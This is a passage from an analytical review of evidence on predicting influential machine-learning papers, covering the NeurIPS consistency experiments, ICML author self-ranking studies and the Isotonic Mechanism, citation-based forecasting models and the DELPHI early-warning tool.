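Here y_ij is the score that reviewer j gives paper i, and f_i is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper. The reviewer's offset, b_j, is positive for a generous reviewer and negative for a harsh one, and ε_ij is reviewer j's private opinion of paper i. Most reviewers handled only about four papers, too few to estimate each person's offset precisely, but the chairs could estimate how much each part varied across the conference. The variance was 1.28 for shared quality, 0.24 for the offsets and 1.27 for private opinion. Once scores are corrected for the offsets, shared quality and private opinion contribute almost equally to the variation, so about 50% of it is subjective.

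The other 50% isn't necessarily objective, because shared quality in this model is whatever the reviewers' scores for a paper have in common, which could reflect a fashion or a blind spot they share.

Averaging several reviews should cancel out much of the reviewers' private opinion. With three reviewers, the variance from private opinion falls to 1.27/3, or about 0.42, and shared quality makes up 75% of the variance in the average score. The average scores of two committees should then correlate at about 0.75. When Cortes and Lawrence simulated such a conference, the committees agreed on about 63% of the accepted papers. But the real committees agreed on only half, and their average scores correlated at 0.55.

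One likely reason is that reviewers of the same paper discussed it. If one reviewer persuaded the others, that person's opinion would look like shared quality in the model. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, cites research on grant panels in which discussion increased agreement within each panel but reduced agreement between panels. If this also happened at NeurIPS, opinion accounts for more than half of the variation.

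### Citations after seven and ten years

In the follow-up, Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' scores with the logarithm of each paper's citation count, so that a few famous papers would not dominate the result. Among accepted papers, the correlation between quality score and citations was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among rejected papers it was 0.22, so those with higher scores were cited somewhat more on average.

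The chairs found only 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, and 427 of those had appeared in other venues. The rest may have been weak, or their authors may have given up on good ideas.

Besides scoring quality, NeurIPS reviewers had to say whether each paper was incremental or "different enough from typical submissions to potentially have a major impact". Among accepted papers, their answers had a correlation of 0.16 with later citations, which is weak but better than the quality score's. The two committees also agreed much less about impact than about quality, with a correlation of 0.27 between their impact answers.

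The best predictor on the form was the reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, at 0.25. The confidence score was meant to show how well a reviewer knew the subject and had checked the details, not how important the paper was. Lawrence suggests that papers with an elegant idea or a clear explanation make reviewers more confident and attract more citations.

One rejected paper collected more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. It may have been *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which NeurIPS rejected that year but one of its workshops accepted. According to Blockchain News, Jeff Dean recalled that the reviewers thought it unlikely to have a significant impact.

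Reviewers' scores can be a better guide to a paper's importance than the conference's decision. Joanne, a user of CSPaper's forum, describes a paper by Saining Xie that NeurIPS rejected over a decade ago despite scores of 8, 8 and 7. AISTATS, a smaller conference, published it and gave it a test-of-time award in 2025.

The same conference accepted the papers that introduced generative adversarial networks and sequence-to-sequence learning, the two winners of its 2024 test-of-time award. If it had chosen papers at random, at the same acceptance rate, it would have accepted both about one time in 16. This is mildly encouraging, but two papers are too few to show much. The correlation of 0.05 measures how well reviewers rank accepted papers in general. Two papers out of 414 can change it by only a few hundredths, so it can't show how well reviewers scored these two or whether they can detect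 the rare exception.

In May 2024, Lawrence updated the counts with three more years of citations and found the same pattern, with very little correlation among accepted papers and a slight one among rejected papers. He concluded that NeurIPS "seems to be good at judging technical skill, but not impact". He also argued that inconsistent reviewing is far better than reviewing that is consistently wrong. The same applies to early-warning monitoring, because a second panel may catch an important paper that the first missed by bad luck, but more panels won't help if all experts share a blind spot.

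### The 2021 repeat

NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, when it had more than five times as many submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports results for 882 papers. This time the area chairs didn't know about the duplicates either. The committees disagreed on 23.0% of the papers, and one committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted. Reviewing had not become noticeably less consistent as the conference grew.

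Many of the disagreements were about borderline papers. Area chairs could mark decisions they were willing to move up or down, and counting such near misses as agreement lowers the split rate to 16.0%. After the decisions were released, the program chairs showed senior committee members the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two had split. In 48% of the responses, these members called the paper borderline and said there was no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they sided with the other. On 24 papers, however, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions.

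The committees' disagreements about the very best submissions matter most for finding pivotal papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues worked out how often the committees would have disagreed if the conference had accepted a larger or smaller share of submissions.

| Which papers the conference accepts | Share of submissions accepted | Accepted papers that the other committee leaves out | The same in a lottery |
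|---|---|---|---|
| Only orals and spotlights | 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% |
| All but the posters marked as borderline | 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| The actual selection | 22.7% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| The actual selection plus borderline rejections | 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |

One committee chose 29 papers as orals or spotlights and the other chose 25, but they had only three in common. Chance alone would have produced about one. Committees that pick so few papers inevitably agree less, because small differences in score decide the outcome. But given the 0.586 correlation between their scores, and assuming that scores follow a bell curve, the committees would probably have shared about seven papers if they had chosen by score alone. Area chairs and program chairs also consider whether a talk would interest a broad audience, and that judgment seems to have added noise.

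When one committee chose a paper as a spotlight, the other committee was no more likely to accept it than it was to accept a poster. The other committee rejected 26 of the 48 spotlights (54%) and 51% of the posters. Only six papers received an oral from either committee. The other committee accepted all six, but none as an oral.

The experiment also provides rare evidence of how consistently reviewers judge possible harm. They could flag a paper for a separate ethics review over concerns such as privacy, security and inappropriate uses. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Most ethical concerns don't involve dangerous AI capabilities, but these results give little reason to think that ordinary reviewers would flag such dangers reliably.

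### Why correlations shrink among accepted papers

Review scores appear to predict citations much better when accepted and rejected papers are analysed together than when each decision category is analysed separately. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2020) ranked all 2,560 submissions to ICLR 2020 by average score and by citations per day. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.46 overall, but only 0.17 among posters and 0.22 among rejected or withdrawn papers. It was about zero among the 107 spotlights and the 48 orals, although a weak relationship could easily go undetected in groups that small.

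Tran and colleagues attribute most of the 0.46 to the exposure a paper gains at a conference. More people hear about an accepted paper, and some of them cite it, so reviewers can make their own predictions come true. In the ICLR data, citation rates differed sharply between accepted and rejected papers, but within each group they showed no visible trend with score.

However, correlations would be lower within each group than across all papers even if acceptance had no effect on citations. This is called range restriction. Suppose that eight papers have review scores from 1 to 8 and that their later impacts, in the same order, are 3, 0, 1, 6, 7, 4, 5 and 10. The correlation is 0.75. If a conference accepts the four papers with the highest scores, whose impacts are 7, 4, 5 and 10, the correlation among them is only 0.49.

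The reviewers in this example are just as good at judging strong papers as weak ones. In both halves, each extra point in score goes with one extra unit of impact on average, and luck adds or subtracts two units. But the accepted papers' scores are closer together, so luck explains more of the difference in their impact. Wang cites the same objection from research on grants, where most studies can follow only the projects that won funding. Correlations calculated only among funded projects are not a valid test of whether the scores predict success.

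So the correlation for all papers probably overstates reviewers' foresight, because acceptance brings citations, and the correlations within groups understate it. *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) points out that a proper test would require a conference to accept some papers at random. The NeurIPS experiments came close, since luck largely decided which committee reviewed a paper. But in both years the chairs accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless they found a fatal flaw. As a result, almost none of the papers that split the committees were rejected, which left little to compare the accepted ones with.

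A rough estimate is still possible if we assume that reviewers judge papers of every quality equally well, that scores follow a bell curve, and that the conference accepts the top quarter. A correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers then implies about 0.3 among all papers, before acceptance has any effect, and about 0.15 among accepted papers. The 0.17 for ICLR posters fits well. The 0.05 for NeurIPS 2014 is lower, but its margin of error is about 0.10 either way, so 0.15 is at the edge of that range.

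### Are reviewers good at rejecting but bad at choosing?

Because of range restriction, reviewers with the same modest skill at every level of paper quality would produce much the same numbers as those in the NeurIPS follow-up. This undermines the common conclusion from the follow-up that reviewers can identify weak papers but cannot pick the best.

Reviewers weren't very consistent about rejection either. If one committee rejected a paper in 2014, there was a 17.5% chance that the other would accept it, compared with 25% in a lottery. Some of the rejected papers were no doubt so weak that nearly anyone would have rejected them, but the cutoff falls within a large group of papers of similar quality.

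Larger samples also show that review scores weakly predict how often accepted papers are cited. Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research*, compared review scores with the logarithm of citations per month. The correlations for individual years were between 0.12 and 0.19 for papers that ICLR accepted from 2018 to 2023, and between 0.085 and 0.103 for 7,801 NeurIPS papers from 2021 to 2023. With so many papers, these correlations are unlikely to be chance, but they are too small to help choose individual papers, since a correlation of 0.1 explains only 1% of the variation.

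Review scores also help predict how often rejected papers will be cited. Wang studied 10,625 submissions that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024 and asked which ones the conference should have accepted if it had had a few more places. Wang measured each paper by its citation percentile after two years among all submissions from the same year. If ICLR had accepted 10% more papers, choosing those with the highest average scores would have beaten a lottery by 6.6 percentile points. With 1% more, the advantage would have been 10.7 points.

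Wang was mainly interested in "golden tickets", which let a single reviewer rescue a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject, and so might save a radical paper with one passionate supporter and several sceptics. After Wang adjusted for the average score, papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did no better than a lottery (estimated difference −1.1 points, 95% interval −3.6 to 1.0). In a separate comparison of 698 pairs of papers with equal average scores, having a reviewer who rated the paper above the acceptance threshold made almost no difference.

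This is good evidence against relying on a single enthusiastic reviewer to find papers that will be cited more than average. It is weaker evidence about pivotal papers because, as Wang warns, a method that doesn't improve results on average might still find more of the extreme successes. Citation records were also available for only 70% of the rejected papers. And reviewers didn't know they were casting a special vote, whereas someone with a single golden ticket might use it more carefully than a high score.

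Even modest foresight could help somewhat if it extended to the most important papers. If review scores and later impact had bell-shaped distributions and a correlation of 0.3, the accepted quarter would contain slightly more than half of the 1% of papers with the greatest later impact, and the top-scoring tenth would contain about three in ten of them. But these studies include too few such papers to confirm that the relationship holds for them. The top 1% of submissions to NeurIPS in 2014 was only 17 papers, and pivotal papers are rarer still.

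### Are reviewers even trying to predict impact?

A defender of peer review might reply that the reviewers' job is to check whether a paper is correct, clear and new, not to predict its influence. A sound paper can deserve publication even if few people ever use it. On this view, the weak correlation between reviewers' judgments and citations isn't a failure of peer review.

NeurIPS has asked its reviewers to consider importance. Its 2014 guidelines listed significance beside quality, clarity and originality, and reserved the top score for "a seminal paper for the ages". The 2021 form also used the word "seminal" for a score of 10. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) reports that the overall rating correlated most strongly with the score for a paper's contribution, followed by the score for soundness. Hoepner and colleagues found that impact and clarity had the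 strongest links to the final score across many venues. These findings don't prove that reviewers judge importance first, since a reviewer who likes a paper may give it high marks for everything, but they suggest that reviewers don't ignore importance.

The 2014 question about major impact is the fairest test because reviewers had to judge impact separately from quality. If they could predict influence but normally had other priorities, their answers should have predicted it much better than their quality scores did. The answers were only slightly better, and the two committees seldom chose the same papers. However, the question allowed only two answers, so reviewers could not distinguish a paper that might reshape the field from one that might influence a few specialists.

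Beygelzimer and colleagues mention a more radical option, in which NeurIPS reviewers would judge whether a paper is technically correct and not how important it seems, as reviewers for journals such as *PLOS One* do. That might make decisions less arbitrary, but a monitor could then learn almost nothing about a paper's importance from its acceptance.

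## Do authors know which of their own papers will matter?

Authors know their papers far better than a reviewer can after a few hours of reading, but they also badly want them accepted. In 2021 NeurIPS asked authors to estimate each submission's chance of acceptance, after telling them that the rate in the past four years had been about 21%. The median estimate was 70%, and the conference accepted 25.8% of submissions. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues report in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* that every group they examined was too optimistic, although authors whom NeurIPS had invited to help with reviewing were less so.

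Rankings are harder to inflate than ratings. An author with three submissions can rate them all excellent but can't rank each one above the other two. The author could declare a three-way tie but would gain nothing by it. But a ranking doesn't show whether even the author's best paper is any good.

NeurIPS also asked authors with several submissions to rank them by scientific contribution. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the rejected one higher about a third of the time. Coauthors who ranked the same two papers also disagreed with each other about a third of the time. If coauthors are equally good judges and make their mistakes independently, each puts a pair in the right order about 79% of the time. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the true figure is lower.

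### The ICML 2023 experiment

The NeurIPS survey compared authors' judgments with reviewers', but not with what happened to the papers later. The best evidence on that comes from ICML 2023. On 26 January, just after the submission deadline, researchers asked authors with more than one submission to rank them by perceived quality, and promised that the answers would not affect any decision. 1,342 authors ranked 2,592 submissions. In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su and colleagues counted citations for the 1,527 papers they could match to a record in Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers. They counted citations over the 16 months from the opening of the conference in July 2023.

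The papers that authors ranked highest received 19.99 citations on average, twice as many as those they ranked lowest. The ratio was about the same for accepted and rejected papers. However, a few heavily cited papers account for much of the difference. Among accepted papers, the median was 8 citations for the highest-ranked and 6 for the lowest-ranked. Among rejected papers, the medians were 3 and 2. The highest-ranked papers therefore usually did only slightly better than the lowest-ranked, but about 4.2% of them passed 100 citations, roughly three times the share of the lowest-ranked.

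Authors knew something about which of their papers would be highly cited. Of the 22 papers that collected more than 150 citations, 17 were ranked first by at least one of their authors, and five were ranked last by at least one. One paper is in both groups because its authors disagreed, and another is in neither. If authors had ranked their papers at random, first and last places would have been about equally common, and a split this lopsided would have occurred only about 1% of the time.

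### Foresight or publicity?

Authors' rankings may reflect early reactions to their papers rather than foresight. Over a quarter of the submissions were online as preprints before the deadline, so some authors had already seen how other researchers responded. Su and colleagues found that favourites went online on 4 March 2023 on average, and lowest-ranked papers on 8 March. This suggests that favourites didn't have a head start, but an author could still have ranked a paper first because people were already excited about it.

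Authors might also have made their predictions come true by promoting their favourites. The favourites still did better when Su and colleagues excluded self-citations. In the first two months after the conference opened, favourites already received more than twice as many citations as the lowest-ranked papers. Papers that cite new work usually take months to appear, so publicity at the conference is unlikely to explain this early lead. But over half of the submissions were online before authors saw their reviews, so authors could have started promoting them long before the conference.

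GitHub stars, which programmers use to bookmark software, show a similar pattern. Accepted favourites with public code averaged 755 stars, against 347 for the lowest-ranked accepted papers. Stars are a useful second measure, but publicity attracts them too. Authors may also put more effort into the code, talks and follow-up work for the paper they believe in. Their rankings could then predict citations because of that effort and publicity, even if the favoured paper's method is no better.

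Sixteen months is also a short time to judge importance, as Su and colleagues acknowledge. They repeated the survey at ICML 2024, ICML 2025 and NeurIPS 2025. The first two produced rankings of 2,184 and 3,171 submissions, and more than 16 months have passed since those two conferences, so the team could now check whether the 2023 result holds up.

### Did authors beat the reviewers?

Su and colleagues conclude that self-rankings predict citations better than review scores do. They sorted each author's papers once by the author's ranking and once by the reviewers' scores. The table shows the average citations of the papers at the top and bottom of each list. It uses the final review scores, after reviewers had a chance to revise them in response to the authors' replies.

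| Papers | Sorted by | Top paper | Bottom paper | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Self-ranking | 27.36 | 13.82 | 13.54 |
| Accepted | Review score | 25.58 | 17.64 | 7.94 |
| Rejected | Self-ranking | 12.41 | 6.36 | 6.05 |
| Rejected | Review score | 9.99 | 9.15 | 0.84 |

Both gaps for self-rankings are statistically significant, and neither gap for review scores is. This doesn't prove authors were better judges than reviewers, because the difference between the two kinds of gap could itself be due to chance.

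Among accepted papers, the comparison depends heavily on the most-cited paper, which received 979 citations. Its authors had ranked it first. Reviewers gave it a final score of 5, lower than its authors' other submissions, and ICML accepted it only as a poster. The comparison covers 280 authors, so this paper adds about 3.5 citations to each average that includes it. Without it, the gap for self-rankings would shrink to about 10 and the gap for review scores would grow to about 11. The paper shouldn't be ignored, because a detector is supposed to catch papers like it, but it is only one case.

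The authors' advantage among rejected papers is less sensitive to outliers, since no paper in that comparison had more than 253 citations. But the comparison is unfair to the reviewers. ICML rejected these papers largely because of the reviewers' scores, so those scores cover a restricted range. The authors' rankings played no part in the decisions, so they were not restricted in this way.

Among the 22 most-cited papers, accepted and rejected together, authors had ranked 17 first, while 14 had the highest review score among an author's submissions and 15 were accepted. The lead of 17 over 14 could easily be chance. The evidence for authors is strongest if they picked all 14 of the papers that reviewers scored highest, plus three more. Even then, if authors and reviewers were equally good at picking, all three would favor the same side a quarter of the time. The evidence is weaker if reviewers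 also caught some papers that authors missed.

Self-rankings look more useful as an addition to peer review than as a replacement. ICML rejected seven of the 22 papers in this group, but authors had ranked four of those seven first. Flagging every paper that was accepted or ranked first would have caught 19 of the 22. Among papers with similar review scores, those that authors ranked first also received more citations than those they ranked last, so authors seem to know something that the scores don't capture.

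### A first place is a weak alarm

If a monitor had flagged every paper that at least one author ranked first, it could have flagged up to 797 of the 1,527 papers (52%), because 797 authors ranked several of their papers. With that many flags, it would have caught 17 of the 22 papers that passed 150 citations in 16 months, a sensitivity of 77%. Its false-positive rate would have been about 52% and its precision 2.1%, barely above the base rate of 1.4%. Coauthors often share a favourite, so the real number of flags would have been lower, but even with half as many, precision would be only about 4%. Pivotal papers are also much rarer than papers that pass this citation threshold.

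Ranking first among many of an author's own papers would be a more selective signal, but few authors submit enough papers to provide one. Only 74 of the 18,535 authors at ICML 2023 had ten or more submissions, and about three-quarters had just one. Since most papers have several authors, 77% of submissions still had at least one author who could rank them against another paper. This kind of monitor would miss the other 23%, including any breakthrough by newcomers who submitted nothing else.

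Rankings by different authors aren't comparable either, because one researcher's second-ranked paper may be pivotal while another's top-ranked paper is poor. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) recommends self-ranking as a limited signal within one author's work, but not to correct for different standards across the field.

Some of the most important work may never go through peer review. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Rejoinder*, their reply to commentators on the ICML experiment, that leading laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek release much of their research as reports without waiting for review.

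### Correcting review scores with a ranking

ICML's main interest in self-rankings is that they might correct noisy review scores. Weijie Su, one of the researchers behind the experiment, proposed a way to do this in 2021, called the Isotonic Mechanism. It makes the smallest changes to an author's scores that bring them into line with the author's ranking. Let y₁, …, yₙ be the average review scores of an author's papers, starting with the author's favourite. The mechanism finds the adjusted scores r₁, …, rₙ that minimize

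(y₁ − r₁)² + … + (yₙ − rₙ)², subject to r₁ ≥ r₂ ≥ … ≥ rₙ

Suppose an author ranks three papers A, B, C from best to worst, and reviewers give them 5, 9 and 6. The scores of A and B contradict the ranking, so the mechanism replaces both with their average, 7. C keeps its 6, which is now below both. A has gained two points and overtaken C, while B has lost two. If several authors of a paper submit rankings, the simplest version of the method runs this calculation for each author and averages the results.

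*The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the 2023 data, tested whether the adjustment makes scores more accurate. The researchers picked one review of each paper at random, adjusted its score to fit the authors' rankings and compared the result with the average of the paper's other reviews. The adjustment reduced the mean squared error by 23%, from 2.57 to 1.97.

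Some of that improvement might have occurred even with random rankings, because averaging the noisy scores of similar papers cancels out part of the noise. But the rankings did contain information. Among the 81 papers with the highest adjusted scores, 32 were ICML orals, and this number fell to 26 when the researchers reversed the rankings of a random fifth of the authors. The top 81 papers by unadjusted score already included 31 orals, though, so the rankings hardly helped at the very top.

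The test also treats other reviewers' opinions as the truth, so it can't show whether the adjustment corrects a blind spot that reviewers share.

### Would authors rank honestly if it counted?

Suppose the author in the example privately agrees with the reviewers that B is the best paper and A the worst. An honest ranking would leave the scores at 9, 6 and 5, while the false one produces 7, 7 and 6. Both sets add up to 20, but the false ranking spreads the points more evenly. Su proved that authors do best by ranking their papers honestly under certain conditions. One condition is that each extra point is worth at least as much to the author as the one before, so the author gains nothing from a more even spread.

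Real conferences don't reward scores in this way. If the cutoff for acceptance is about 6.5, the honest ranking gets one paper accepted and the false one gets two. Several commentators raised this problem, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Dinghuai Zhang. Others pointed out that professors might favour the papers of students who are about to look for jobs. Wang and Shi (2025) add in *From Authors to Reviewers* that the proof assumes a single conference, while real authors can try different strategies year after year.

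The 2023 survey avoided these problems because the rankings had no consequences. When the researchers asked authors whether they would give the same ranking if it had consequences, 59.4% said they probably would, and the rest were unsure or would not. In *Rejoinder*, Su and colleagues concede that the mechanism "may fail in practice even when the formal result remains correct". They propose starting with uses in which authors have little to gain by lying, and running experiments in which the rankings have real consequences.

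They also respond to the complaint that the method favours prolific authors, whose longer lists give it more information. The adjustment cut the error from 2.16 to 1.00 for the two authors who ranked 17 papers each, but only from 2.55 to 2.17 for authors with two papers. Splitting long lists by topic and adjusting each part separately makes the benefits more equal, with adjusted errors of 1.35 and 2.10, and still reduces the overall error by about 21%.

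Wang and Shi would rather have reviewers rank the papers they have read. In their main simulation, the typical error was 0.850 with plain averages, 0.787 with authors' rankings, 0.752 with reviewers' rankings and 0.709 with both. Wang and Shi realistically assumed that some reviewers are systematically harsher than others, but when they removed that bias, reviewers' rankings made the estimates slightly worse. They also assumed that authors rank their own papers perfectly, although real coauthors often disagree.

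### How ICML used self-rankings in 2026

ICML 2026 was the first ICML to give self-rankings a formal role in reviewing, though a small one. Su and Su explain in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that authors with several submissions could choose to rank them by quality and significance just after the deadline. The organizers planned to use these rankings to adjust the first review scores, then sort papers into a few categories by the size of the adjustment. Area chairs would see each paper's category and could respond to a large adjustment by rereading the reviews or finding an emergency reviewer.

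Area chairs would not see whether the adjustment had raised or lowered the score. In the earlier example, A and B would both have a gap of two points and fall into the same category, even though the author's ranking implies that reviewers underrated one and overrated the other. Hiding the direction protects against bias and weakens the incentive to lie, but it also means area chairs can't tell from the flag that authors believe they have something special. A paper that both authors and reviewers ranked first would have no gap.

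The conference also hosted a randomized experiment on how the length of a ranking affects the results. In May, Su and colleagues expected to report findings by the end of 2026, but none appear to have been published by early December. In *What the ICML 2026 Communications Chairs Were Up To*, Kamath, Gorman and Emerson describe blog posts on AI use in reviewing and on an AI tool for authors, but mention no results on self-ranking. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports a separate randomized experiment at the conference.

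A monitor looking for pivotal advances would do better to ask authors about them directly. Bengio and Zhang suggest asking authors to judge their papers separately on novelty, rigour and likely long-term impact. Su and colleagues like the idea and say a conference could ask authors which of their papers belong in the top 30% or 50% for long-term impact. Those categories are much too broad to single out a pivotal paper, but a conference could ask about the top 1% just as easily. Honesty would then be a bigger problem, because authors who expected naming a paper to trigger a security review might choose not to name it.

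All of this assumes that authors understand their own papers. That was a safe assumption in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, but it is less safe now. *AI代写论文露馅？*, a September 2026 article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes authors who were suspected of having AI write their submissions to the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* and could not answer an editor's questions about their papers. Authors like these have no inside knowledge to draw on when they rank their own papers.

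## How soon do citations and online attention reveal an important paper?

A monitor that doesn't trust reviewers or authors can wait to see what other researchers do with a paper. Waiting improves the evidence but also gives AI developers more time to use the method.

### The first year of citations

*Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?* (Church, Chandrasekar and colleagues, 2024) compares how well a paper's future citations can be predicted from the venue that published it and from its early returns, the citations it collects in its first months or year. The study uses yearly citation counts from Semantic Scholar for papers published in 2016, including 3,710 in computational linguistics (from the ACL Anthology collection) and about a million in biomedicine. The table shows how closely citations in each early year correlate with citations in 2023.

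| Citations received in | Correlation with 2023, linguistics | Correlation with 2023, biomedicine |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 2017 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 2018 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 2019 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

The first row is low partly because a paper from November 2016 had only weeks to collect citations that year. Venue was much more weakly correlated with citations. Among the linguistics papers, no venue had a correlation above 0.14 with citations in any year from 2016 to 2019.

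Correlation makes venue look less informative than it is, because a yes-or-no fact can't correlate strongly with citation counts that a few famous papers dominate. Papers from the main ACL conference averaged 18.7 citations in 2020, against 9.9 for the whole collection. A reader also knows the venue as soon as the conference accepts the paper, but has to wait for citations.

Still, early citations are a much better signal than anything reviewers or authors have offered. In 2017, 190 of the 3,710 linguistics papers (5%) received at least 20 citations. Church and colleagues report that this group had an h-index of 71 in 2020, meaning that 71 of its papers had at least 71 citations each. The h-index of all 3,710 papers was 73. Flagging the 190 papers would therefore have caught nearly all of the roughly 70 papers that were most cited three years later, and a little under 40% of the flagged papers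 would have been among them. But the flagging would have happened one to two years after publication, and early citations predict only more citations.

Those citations may not reflect a gain in capability. According to *ICLR, NeurIPS & ICML Conference Analysis* (2025), a personal web page with counts from December 2025, the most-cited paper of ICLR 2025 was the one on Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), with 1,156 citations less than 20 months after the preprint. Only about 1% of the ICLR papers in the dataset have that many. A monitor that relied on early citation counts would have ranked KANs first, long after a fair comparison had explained most of their advantage. In the same data, a NeurIPS 2023 paper on using language models as judges has more citations (3,519) than one on direct preference optimization (3,284), which many developers adopted as a simpler way to train models on human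 preferences.

Comparing a paper only with others of its own age can produce a signal sooner. In 2008 the physicist Mark Newman gave 2,407 papers on network science a z-score:

z = (c − average) / standard deviation

Here c is the paper's citation count, and the other two numbers describe papers published at about the same time. A recent paper with ten citations can therefore outrank an older one with 100. In *Prediction of highly cited papers*, a rare prospective test, Newman (2013) checked the results five years later. He left out papers with fewer than five citations in 2008. The 50 highest-scoring papers among the rest had gained a median of 238 citations, compared with 10 for all papers.

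Choosing the 50 papers that already had the most citations would have done even better, with a median gain of 376, but Newman says he wanted papers that were not yet famous. His picks typically had 5.24 times as many citations in 2013 as in 2008, against 2.48 times for the 50 most cited and 2.00 for all papers. He also reports that his picks gained 15 times as many citations as random groups with the same total in 2008. That comparison overstates his success, because two papers in the dataset had more than 2,500 citations each, and a random group could match the total with a couple of famous papers and fill the other places with ordinary ones.

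### Forecasting the whole curve

Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, tried to predict a paper's citations for decades ahead. Their model combines three processes. Researchers tend to cite papers that already have many citations, so the rich get richer. Interest in a paper fades as it ages. And some papers are more attractive than others from the start, a property that the model calls fitness. The chance that new work cites paper i at age t is proportional to the product of the three:

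η_i × c_i(t) × P_i(t)

where η_i is fitness, c_i(t) is the number of citations so far, and P_i(t) is a curve that rises and then slowly falls. This leads to a formula for the paper's total citations at age t:

c_i(t) = m [exp(λ_i Φ((ln t − μ_i)/σ_i)) − 1]

The constant m is the average number of references in a paper, which Wang and colleagues set to 30, and Φ is the cumulative area under the bell curve, which rises from 0 to 1. The other three numbers vary from paper to paper. Relative fitness, λ, determines the total number of citations the paper will ever receive, m(e^λ − 1). Immediacy, μ, determines how soon they arrive, and the bulk take about e^μ years. Longevity, σ, determines how long a period they are spread over.

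Two hypothetical papers show why the model needs years of data. Both have a σ of 1. The first has a λ of 1 and an e^μ of two years. The second has a λ of 3 but is slower, with an e^μ of 5.3 years. After one year, the first has eight citations and the second has five. After two years, both have about 19. After five years, the first has 38 and the second has 95, and they eventually reach about 52 and 573. The early curves differ in shape, which hints at this outcome, but a few chance citations can hide the difference.

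Using the first five years of data on physics papers from the 1960s, the model predicted a range for each paper's citations 25 years later, and 93.5% of papers fell within their range. Ten years of data made the forecasts more accurate. However, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the link between early and late citations does not hold for the papers with the greatest long-term impact, which are the hardest to recognize early.

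Other researchers disputed even the general result. Wang (a different Wang), Mei and Hicks repeated the analysis in *Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014) and got absurd parameter values for 14.75% of papers. Their forecasts were worse than forecasts based only on short-term citations. The model's developers replied in *Response to comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014) that this was overfitting, in which a flexible formula fits noise. They said a standard correction prevents it and that the model beats the simple method.

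The correction would not solve the problem with exceptional papers. *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited* (Reia and Fontanari, 2021) followed 4,669 physics papers from the 1960s for 50 years and sorted them by the shape of their citation curves. One group of 374 papers started slowly, receiving only about 7% of their citations in the first two years. About 60% of them ended up in the most-cited tenth of the sample, where they made up nearly half of the papers. Yet after two years, the slow group had about as many citations per paper as the rest. Even with ten years of data, the best model's forecasts for this group were off by about 40% on average. The sample excluded papers with fewer than ten citations in their first five years, so the slowest starters were missing.

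Machine-learning papers spread much faster than printed physics journals did in the 1960s, so a similar model might need less time today. To be useful to a monitor, it would have to work within a few months instead of five years.

### DELPHI

In a more ambitious attempt, James Weis and Joseph Jacobson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built DELPHI (Dynamic Early-warning by Learning to Predict High Impact) to find important biotechnology papers sooner than citation counts can. According to Times Higher Education's *Artificial intelligence tool predicts 'seminal' research* (2021), DELPHI learned from almost 1.7 million papers published since 1980. It used 29 features of each paper's authors, journal, citations and surrounding research networks.

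DELPHI is designed to identify papers that will rank in the top 5% by centrality, adjusted for age, five years after publication. A paper is central if well-connected papers cite it, so a citation from an influential paper counts for more than one from an obscure paper. In MIT News' *Using machine learning to predict high-impact research*, Weis says that among papers with the same number of citations, those with more impact spread beyond their own field, while low-impact papers fail to reach "an expanding group of people".

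In a blinded test on past papers, DELPHI identified 19 of 20 biotechnologies that experts considered seminal. It also found 60% of what its developers call hidden gems, important papers that a citation threshold would miss. Times Higher Education reports that two-year citation counts produced about 40% "false positives" and that DELPHI halved this. If "false positives" means the share of flagged papers that were flagged wrongly, DELPHI raised precision from about 60% to about 80%.

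Flagging 19 out of 20 seminal papers is a sensitivity of 95%, but the precision for such papers would be very low. The top 5% of 1.7 million papers is 85,000, and if DELPHI flags about that many, someone looking for 20 breakthroughs would have to search through them all. At ICML 2026, flagging 5% of submissions would have picked out more than 1,200.

Weis and Jacobson also made real forecasts. The supplement to their 2021 paper, *Learning on knowledge graph dynamics provides an early warning of impactful research*, lists papers from 2018 that DELPHI predicted would be in the top 5% by 2023. They trained DELPHI on data up to 2017, then gave it the new papers' data from 2018 and 2019. By 2019, half of the listed papers already had at least 140 citations, and one, on combining data from single cells, had 1,040. A reader could have chosen many of them from citation counts alone.

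Nobody seems to have published a check of these forecasts since 2023. Even a perfect score would mean little without comparing it to the score from picking the most-cited papers of 2019, the simple method that beat Newman's on total citations.

It is also debatable how early DELPHI can identify important papers. Weis told MIT News that it finds overlooked ones within a year of publication. But *MIRAI* (Li and Jacobson, 2026), co-written by one of DELPHI's developers, describes DELPHI's need for data "gathered years after publication" as a limitation and proposes a system that reads only a paper's title, abstract and date.

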